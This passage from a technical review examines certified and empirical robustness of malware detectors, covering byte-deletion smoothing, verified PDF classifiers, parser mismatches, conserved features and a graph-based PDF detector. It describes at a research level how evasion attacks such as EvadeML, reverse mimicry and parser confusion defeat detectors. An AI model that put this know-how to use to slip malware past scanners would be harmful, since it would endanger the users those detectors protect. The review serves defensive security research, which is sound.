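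The principle is easiest to see for substitutions. Suppose an attacker has overwritten r bytes. If a copy happens to lose all r of them, it is identical to the copy that the same deletions would have made from the original file, so it gets the same vote. This happens in a share p^r of the copies, and only the other votes can change. If μ is the share of malicious votes before the attack, then

share of malicious votes after r edits ≥ μ − (1 − p^r)

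Huang and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions. With p = 99.5% and 100 edits, p^r is 0.606. A file with 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 95 − 39.4 = 55.6% of them, so its classification does not change.

Running the classifier on every possible copy is infeasible, so the detector estimates μ from a random sample of on the order of a thousand copies and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, whereas the vote count for fixed windows is exact.

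With p = 99.5%, Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. By the formula, a file needs at least 97.4% of the votes to be certified at that distance, so the vote was nearly unanimous on most files. A better classifier could not have extended the guarantee much further, because even with every vote, the guaranteed share falls below half after 138 edits. The table compares this ceiling, calculated from the formula, with the published results. The median radius is the distance that half of the test files reach or exceed.

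| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files (%) | Median radius in bytes | Ceiling in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.9 | | |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

Certifying more edits requires deleting more of each file. To certify 10,000 edits, the detector would have to recognise malware from about 70 bytes out of every million. The figures are also for the easier of two datasets. On the harder one, accuracy already fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at 99% deletion.

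Huang and colleagues extended the guarantee for malware by having the detector flag a file when only a small minority of copies look malicious, which forces an attacker to change far more votes. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large needs a threshold of about 5% of the votes or less.

Whether a radius of 128 bytes is useful depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues point out that signature rules, which look for particular byte patterns, often depend on fewer bytes than that. In a test with a widely used set of rules, 83% of matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so changing those bytes would have defeated the rule. Gibert and colleagues object that attacks on learned detectors usually inject thousands of bytes. Their experiments include insertions of 4,096 and 10,000 bytes, far more than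 any radius in the table.

The objection to the certificate is sound, but their experimental comparison with RS-Del is flawed. They set the probability of deleting a byte to 3%, which they describe as the original setting. At 3%, the certified radius is zero, because a single edited byte survives in 97% of the copies. Huang and colleagues tested a version that deletes 97% and keeps 3%, which may explain the mix-up. At 3% deletion, the weakened RS-Del caught 66% under the combined attack, but this doesn't show how the published design would have performed. In Huang's tests, RS-Del had a lower evasion rate than plain MalConv under four of six attacks, most of which went well beyond the certified distance.

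### A limited amount, or any amount in one place

All the certificates for raw bytes cover only a limited amount of change by an attacker, while the PDF properties cover any amount of change, provided it occurs in certain places.

| Guarantee | Permitted edits | Limit on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| PDF property B | insertion in any one branch | none |
| PDF property E | insertion in all branches | none |
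| RS-Del with 99.5% deletion | any edits, anywhere | 138 bytes |
| DRSM | one replaced run of bytes | less than half of the file |
| Gibert and colleagues | inserted content | less than the size of the original file |

The PDF properties need no limit on added content because a Hidost feature never exceeds 1, however much someone adds. In a majority vote, however, every added window counts, so enough benign content can outvote any malware. The malicious PDF that EvadeML enlarged to 14 times its original size would far exceed the limit for executables. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and show that detection falls sharply once the added content is as large as the original program.

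Their certificate still makes evasion harder, since a few thousand bytes were often enough to fool the plain networks. But an attacker can easily add enough content to exceed its limit. For a malicious program of 200 kilobytes, the guarantee ends once the attacker adds another 200 kilobytes of benign material, which doesn't make the file hard to send or run.

A different voting rule could remove the limit. If one window classified as malicious were enough to flag a file, adding windows could not hide it, because the original windows would still be classified as before. But this rule could cause many false alarms. A benign one-megabyte program has about 2,000 windows of 512 bytes. If the classifier wrongly flagged one window in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 86% of such programs. The majority vote avoids this by tolerating many wrong windows, but that tolerance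 also lets an attacker hide malware by adding benign windows.

### Certificates for PDFs and Android apps

Smoothing can also protect detectors that use feature vectors. CertRob, which Gao and Yan published in 2024, applies it to PDF malware. According to *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026), CertRob restricts which features the smoothing may alter and ranks them by Shapley values, which divide a model's score among its features. It is meant to withstand changes both to feature vectors and to real files. How much it adds to the earlier PDF guarantees depends on how its certificate measures changes. If it covered changes up to a set number of Hidost features, that number would have to reach 1,195 to cover every insertion under /Pages.

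Recent Android work relies more on tests than on proofs. *DeepTrust* (2025) estimates robust accuracy by measuring how much malware a detector still catches after an attacker has changed 25, 50 or 100 features. One experiment trained the detector on a blend of the true labels and a random forest's predictions. Giving the predictions a small weight improved detection under attack, but a large weight made it worse. MalSets, the monotone Android detector, does have a guarantee, but only against added content.

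### Noise on a tenth of the features

Giri and colleagues offer a certificate for Windows programs described by 2,381 features, such as byte frequencies and header details. They sort the features into groups of about 50. The detector makes 50 altered copies of each file's features. In every copy, it sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, then adds random noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. A set of decision trees classifies each copy, and the file receives the majority label.

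The certificate uses a formula from image recognition. As *Position* sets out, the original method adds noise from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, to the whole input. With two classes, the formula reduces to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where q is a cautious lower estimate of the majority's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. No change smaller than R can then alter the verdict, where the size of a change is the ordinary straight-line distance between two feature vectors. In an example from Giri and colleagues, σ is 0.3 and 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious". This gives q ≈ 0.78 and R ≈ 0.23.

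The formula depends on noise in every feature. The noise blurs the difference between two nearby files, so in most copies the classifier can't respond to a small change. In the method of Giri and colleagues, each feature is set to zero in 20% of the copies and receives noise in 8%. In the other 72%, the feature reaches the classifier unaltered, so the classifier can respond to even the slightest change in it.

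A one-feature example shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose the base classifier labels a copy benign if the feature is above 5.05 and malicious otherwise, as a decision tree might. A malicious file has a feature value of 5.00. Only noise can raise it above the threshold, so about 96% of copies are labelled malicious. If 48 out of 50 copies are labelled malicious, the formula gives a certified radius of just over 0.2. An attacker then raises the feature to 5.10, a change of 0.1, which is within that radius. Every copy in which noise leaves the feature unaltered is now labelled benign, and the verdict changes to benign too.

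With noise in every copy, the same file would have received only about 57% of the votes. The formula would then have given a radius of 0.05, which is exactly the distance to the line. So the formula is correct, but it does not apply to this kind of noise.

Deleting groups of features can't make the certificate valid either. If an attacker changes features in one group, that group is missing from only 20% of the copies, so up to 80% of the votes could change. A vote-counting certificate like RS-Del's would require each group to be absent from more than half of the copies.

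Even a valid certificate would cover very little, because a unanimous vote with 50 copies and σ = 0.3 gives a radius of about 0.3. Unless the features are rescaled first, adding one section to a program raises a count by 1, more than three times that radius.

Giri and colleagues also tested their detector on malware rewritten by a metamorphic engine, a tool that changes a program's instructions without changing what it does. They conclude that this significantly degrades an unprotected classifier, but their unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. If the test used all of the roughly 5,300 malicious files set aside for testing, the difference is about three files. Most of the rewritten programs had features almost identical to the originals, so the smoothed detector had little to defend against.

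Large differences appeared only after the researchers also corrupted the feature vectors at random. With noise in 40% of the groups, the unprotected classifier detected 84.14% of the rewritten malware and the smoothed one detected 99.60%. This tests resistance to the kind of random damage that the smoothed classifier was trained on. The researchers did not design the noise to make the malware look benign, or check that a working program could have the resulting features.

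A similar experiment with MalConv shows that random damage is very different from evasion. When Giri and colleagues corrupted 40% of the bytes in each file, the plain network's accuracy fell from 98.70% to 65.54%, while the smoothed version reached 94.76%. But the plain network detected all of the malware and its only errors were benign files misclassified as malicious, so an attacker would have gained nothing by corrupting files this way.

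## Do the guarantees hold for real files, newer malware and better features?

A detector that reads raw bytes takes the file itself as input, so a certificate for the input also covers the file. The PDF proofs are less direct because they start from a feature vector. A program called a parser first finds the objects in the file and follows the references between them, and a further step turns the result into that vector.

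Let φ(x) be the vector that this software produces for the file x. Chen and colleagues prove that the verdict is malicious for every vector in a box around φ(x). For the proof to cover an edited file y, another statement has to be true as well:

if y is a permitted edit of x, then φ(y) lies in the box around φ(x)

The verifier doesn't check this, because it analyses the network and not the parser. The statement can fail even if the parser makes no mistakes. Suppose the script in the example PDF is also listed under /Names/JavaScript. Hidost records the script's /Filter and /Length entries only under the shorter path, /OpenAction/JS. If an attacker deletes /OpenAction, Hidost records them under the next-shortest path, which starts with /Names. Some features then rise from 0 to 1 even though the attacker has only deleted content, so the vector lies outside the deletion box.

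A parser that misreads the file causes more trouble. If someone inserts pages into the example PDF, Adobe Reader may accept the new objects while the detector's parser misreads them and loses the /OpenAction branch. All five features in that branch then fall to 0. The resulting vector combines an insertion with a deletion, which none of the five properties covers. If the parser crashes instead, it produces no vector, and the operator has to decide whether to block or deliver the file.

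### When the parser and the victim's reader disagree

Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They modified Adobe Reader to log every script it ran when it opened a file. They then compared the log with the output of four analysis tools on 163,306 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Version 11 of Reader ran scripts from 1,443 malicious files, defined as those that at least 15 products had flagged. The table shows in how many of these files each tool found no script.

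| Tool | Malicious files with no script found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Origami | 434 | 30.1% |
| libpdfjs | 429 | 29.7% |
| PDFiD, which only searches for keywords | 423 | 29.3% |
| jsunpack-n | 11 | 0.8% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of tool, which the published average of 22.47% doesn't show. jsunpack-n appears to be designed to handle many of the tricks in these files. libpdfjs is built on Poppler, the parser that Hidost uses. But the test used an old version of Poppler and looked only for scripts, so it doesn't mean that Hidost's vectors are wrong for 30% of malware.

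Some failures were programming errors, such as mishandled comments. Others occurred because a tool didn't support parts of the format, including newer kinds of encryption and forms that can contain scripts. The PDF standard is also vague in places, and Reader tries to open files that don't follow the standard. Carmony and colleagues concluded from the malicious files they examined that attackers were already exploiting these differences.

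They then combined several such oddities in one malicious PDF and confirmed that the exploit still worked in Reader. Detection fell from 30 of 55 antivirus products before the changes to none of 57 afterwards. PDFrate was less affected, since few of its features depend on reading the script, and the score from its Contagio-trained model fell only from 86.4% to 70%. But when the researchers hid the disguised payload in a tax form, the score fell to 7.8%. Two other versions of PDFrate, trained on different files, rated the malicious form as more benign than the original.

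One remedy is to use Reader itself as the parser. When Carmony and colleagues gave a script-based detector called PJScan the scripts logged by version 9.5 of Reader, its detection rate rose from 68% to 96%, and its false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.18% to 0.32%. With version 11, the detection rate was 94%, but only of the 1,021 malicious files that this version could open properly. That is about 960 detections, fewer than the roughly 990 of the original PJScan, so version 11 improves protection only if the files it can't open properly are blocked as malformed. Reader also took about four seconds per file, compared with 0.05 seconds for libpdfjs. The two versions interpreted two of the malicious files differently, so a guarantee about "what the victim's reader does" applies to a particular version.

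More recent parsers still fail on malformed files. For *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu and colleagues ran six parsers on about 65,000 PDFs from Contagio and a newer collection. The 2024 version of Poppler crashed on 632 files, MuPDF on 238 and an older parser, pdfrw, on 4,640. Their own parser, Poir, never crashed, because it repairs damaged objects by adding missing brackets or empty values. But the test counted only crashes. A repair is a guess about how a PDF reader would treat the damage, so a parser can finish a file and still produce the wrong vector.

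Chen and colleagues used a version of pdfrw modified to handle malformed malware. It still could not process 32 of their 3,448 malicious test files, and they left these out of the verified robust accuracy (VRA). For insertions confined to one branch, counting them as failures would lower the VRA of Robust A+B from 91.86% to about 91.0%. An attacker could make such files much more common by deliberately confusing the parser. A mail gateway could defend against this by delivering a copy rebuilt from what its parser found, since the copy would lack anything the parser had missed, but rebuilding would damage some legitimate documents.

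### What a score on old malware predicts

The proof for a file from 2013 still holds in 2026, but a VRA predicts how well a detector will do on new malware only if the new files resemble the test files. Chen and colleagues themselves called this a poor assumption in 2021, when they turned to global properties.

Every region includes the unaltered file, so the VRA on any collection can't exceed the share of its malware that the detector catches without any attack. Liu and colleagues tested Robust A+B+E, the network verified for all three kinds of edit, on a newer collection of 21,000 malicious PDFs from a 2022 research dataset and 24,000 benign PDFs from the internet. The network caught 97.04% of the unaltered malware, down from 99.97% on Contagio, so its VRA on the newer files is at most 97.04% for any property and could be far lower. Measuring it for property E, insertion in all branches,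 would require checking one box per file, or about a seventh of the boxes that the original study checked for property B.

The network's false positive rate changed far more, rising from 1.89% on Contagio to 25.28% on the newer files. At that rate, a mail provider scanning a million PDFs, 1,000 of them malicious, would get about 250,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 260 would be correct. Such a detector would be unusable, so its proofs would have little value even if they all still held.

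Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to benign PDFs changing faster than malicious ones. That may be part of it, but their two collections also come from different sources. The newer benign files include bills, books and interactive forms, and one source appears to be a set that the PDF Association, an industry body, calls its "stressful" corpus. The PDFs in a mail provider's traffic might be easier to classify. To measure decay over time, researchers would have to collect files from the same source every year and test one fixed detector on all of them.

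Retraining on recent files is an obvious answer, and it takes only about an hour and a half for this network on a desktop computer. But each new version would need to be verified again, and its VRA and FPR might not match those on Contagio.

### PDFs that need no exploit

The proofs also assume a kind of malware that may no longer be typical. The Contagio files attack the PDF reader, which was still a common route in 2014. Carmony and colleagues cite a Kaspersky report that ranked Adobe Reader as the third most exploited target that year, with 5% of attacks. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) reports that macros in Microsoft Office documents played a major role in spreading malware by then, although researchers kept disclosing critical flaws in Reader.

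Liu and colleagues describe PDFs as the most common malicious attachments in phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords or open harmful files. Their source is a 2022 infographic from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, so the claim is second-hand and four years old. The claim also doesn't separate PDFs that contain an exploit from those that only contain a link. Exploits have not disappeared, though. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 flaw in PDF.js, a browser-based PDF reader, that let a document execute scripts.

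An invoice that links to the supplier's website has the same Hidost vector as a copy that links to a fake login page instead. No training or verification can make a structural detector that uses these features tell the two files apart. If it accepts the invoice, it also accepts the copy, without the attacker doing anything more to evade it.

The experiments with working malware also included no such files, because Chen and colleagues' seed files all contacted the network when opened, and a link does nothing until someone clicks it.

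### Features the exploit cannot do without

These problems support a rival view, that the choice of features matters more than the method of training. Tong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, which compares two ways of retraining a detector. One uses feature vectors whose numbers an attack has changed, and the other uses working PDFs produced by EvadeML. EvadeML then attacked each retrained detector, starting from 100 malicious files that the retraining had not used. The table gives the percentage of these files that each detector still caught.

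| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on altered vectors | Retrained on working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost, 2016 version | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFrate, features reduced to 0 or 1 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The 16% in the first row is a corrected figure. EvadeML originally appeared to evade this detector on every file, but Tong and colleagues found that a programming error had made it use the wrong feature vectors.

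The most striking result is in the last row. Replacing each of PDFrate's values with 1 if it is above zero, and 0 otherwise, discards most of the information. Yet the detector stayed about as accurate on ordinary files, and EvadeML failed on all 100 seeds without any retraining. One likely reason is that raising a font count from 0 to 70 now has no more effect than adding a single font. But binary features alone don't protect a detector, since both versions of Hidost use them too.

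Hidost's robustness to altered vectors only partly carried over to working attacks. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in the retraining, which could make changes that would disable the malware. Their remedy is to identify conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. In the example PDF, /OpenAction/JS is a plausible candidate because the script doesn't run without it, but /Type is not. Training-set statistics can't distinguish conserved features from shortcut features, such as a missing author name, which may be just as strong a sign of malware.

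The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds conserved features automatically, using a sandbox to check whether the malware still works. They then repeated the retraining on altered vectors, but kept the attack from changing the conserved features. They report that this made the method effective for Hidost as well. The resulting detectors also stayed robust against several other attacks, including one designed to hide the conserved features from the parser. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files scored 96% and 98% in the table but were fragile against other attacks.

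Chen and colleagues cite this work as showing that robustness to feature changes can carry over to working malware. For the Hidost features they use, the evidence is weaker than the citation suggests, because it depends on holding the conserved features fixed, which their training doesn't do. This doesn't matter inside a proved region, where the proof covers both working and broken files, but it does matter for attackers who go beyond the region.

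The two ideas could be combined. The deletion box for /OpenAction in the example has five free features and 32 vectors. If the property fixed the four features the script needs to run, only /Length would be free and the box would shrink to two vectors. The network would no longer have to flag files that have lost their script, which might reduce false alarms. However, a feature is conserved only if changing it alone breaks the malware. Moving the script to another part of the file changes several features together, which is how the adaptive attack easily evaded the monotone PDF classifier. A property with fixed features would not cover this change.

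### Reading a PDF like a program

Liu and colleagues take the argument about features further. They argue that robust training on Hidost or PDFrate features can't solve the underlying problem, so they replaced the features and used no robust training. Their detector adapts a method for analyzing ordinary programs, in which tools turn machine code into readable instructions and graph the jumps between blocks of code. The detector's graph instead shows the objects in a PDF and the references between them.

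Their parser writes each entry of an object as a line with four fields: the object's number, the entry's name, the type of its value and the value itself. A later step keeps only the name and the type and joins them into one word. The table shows this for the first object of the example PDF.

| Object | Name | Type | Value | Word that the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-0 | /Type | name | /Catalog | Type_name |
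| 1-0 | /OpenAction | dict | | OpenAction_dict |
| 1-0 | /OpenAction/JS | ref | 2-0 | OpenAction/JS_ref |
| 1-0 | /OpenAction/S | name | /JavaScript | OpenAction/S_name |
| 1-0 | /Pages | ref | 3-0 | Pages_ref |

A BERT language model treats each object as a sentence made of these words. It learns from unlabelled PDFs by filling in hidden words and predicting whether one object refers to another. After this pre-training, it turns each object into a list of 512 numbers. A graph neural network then combines each object's numbers with those of linked objects and classifies the whole file.

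The graph preserves the pattern of references that Hidost discards. But without the values, the model never receives the address of a link or the text of a script, so the invoice with the fake login page would still look the same as the real one. The words also keep any unusual spelling of a name. PDF allows each letter to be written as a code, which gives /JavaScript at least 1,024 equivalent spellings, and the language model can learn only those that occur in its training files. Decoding names before building the features would remove this weakness.

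### Which comparisons hold up

On Contagio, the best locally run version of the detector reached 99.93% accuracy with an FPR of 0.07%, the same FPR as the ordinary network of Chen and colleagues. On the newer collection, its accuracy was 96.62%. To compare it with earlier work, Liu and colleagues ran two rival detectors, Robust A+B+E and a Hidost-based detector retrained with seven conserved features, using model files released by the original researchers. Robust A+B+E reached 99.15% accuracy on Contagio, exactly the same as in the original work. The next table gives percentages, and its last column covers malicious payloads hidden in benign documents.

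| Detector | FPR, Contagio | FPR, newer files | Malware detected, newer files | Reverse-mimicry files detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89 | 25.28 | 97.04 | over 50 |
| Conserved features | 4.96 | 12.59 | 97.31 | over 50 |
| Graph detector, language model pre-trained on Contagio | 0.11 | 8.60 | 97.82 | 42 |
| Graph detector, language model also pre-trained on the newer files | 0.07 | 4.77 | 98.14 | 100 |

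The headline results come from the last row, where the language model had already trained, without labels, on the newer collection. It had therefore learned the vocabulary and structure of the test files. The third row is a fairer comparison with the rival detectors, whose developers had only Contagio. The graph detector still has far fewer false alarms in that row, but catches fewer reverse-mimicry files than the verified network.

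Even the FPR of 4.77% is high. If 1,000 of a million PDFs were malicious, it would produce almost 48,000 false alarms, and about 2% of all alarms would be correct. The method's FPR is 68 times higher on the newer collection than on Contagio, although Liu and colleagues say that changes in files over time affect it minimally.

They also claim that rivals of comparable robustness have an FPR 71 times theirs. This is the ratio of 4.96% to 0.07%, so it applies only to the conserved-feature detector. The ratio for Robust A+B+E is 27. Robust A+B has an FPR of 0.56%, eight times theirs, but it caught no reverse-mimicry files in the original study, so it isn't comparably robust.

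Some of the figures they quote from other work are wrong. They say that Chen and colleagues' method raises the FPR by 1.78%, but in the original paper 1.78% is the FPR of a monotone classifier trained for comparison. They also give 50.8% as the success rate of an attack, when it is the share of files that the network detected.

Another reason the results for attacks on features are hard to compare is that the attacks could make different changes. The gradient attack that evaded Robust A+B+E on every file could flip any Hidost feature. The gradient attack on the graph detector could only add or remove references between objects, and the detector still classified 98% of the files correctly. The gap between 0% and 98% is therefore weak evidence of which detector is more robust.

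### A perfect test result and a partial proof

The 100% in the table comes from reverse mimicry, the only attack in the study that produced working files. Reverse mimicry lies outside all five properties, so none of the PDF proofs could have established this result. The test also ran the whole system, including the parser, on files that still behaved maliciously in a sandbox.

But the attack doesn't adapt to the detector, and Liu and colleagues did not run an EvadeML-style adaptive search on working files. They started from 500 malicious files and don't say how many still worked after the change. Even if all 500 did, zero evasions would be compatible with a true evasion rate of about 0.6%.

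Robust A+B+E has a VRA of only 88.99% for property E, but for those files the proof rules out evasion by any insertion. Failed attacks on the graph detector, however many, cannot establish the same for it. The proof does not cover false alarms on newer documents or a payload in a tax form.

Liu and colleagues don't prove any robustness property of their detector, and the methods used for the PDF networks would not transfer easily. A Hidost vector always has 3,514 entries, each at most 1, but every object inserted into the graph adds another 512 numbers, and an attacker can insert any number of objects. If the network adds up the numbers of neighbouring objects, as in the published formula, the total has no upper limit, which is the same obstacle that ruled out PDFrate's counts. If it averages them, as in the paper's description, inserted objects can dilute the malicious one. A malicious object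 contributes a tenth of the average when it is one of ten objects and a thousandth when it is one of a thousand.

One of their experiments suggests that dilution is a real danger. When they removed the graph and classified each file by the plain average of its objects' numbers, accuracy on the newer files hardly changed, at 96.10%, but detection of the reverse-mimicry files fell from 100% to zero. The graph therefore seems to protect against this attack. It would take a proof, or at least an adaptive attack on working files, to show how far that protection extends to an attacker who also chooses the references.
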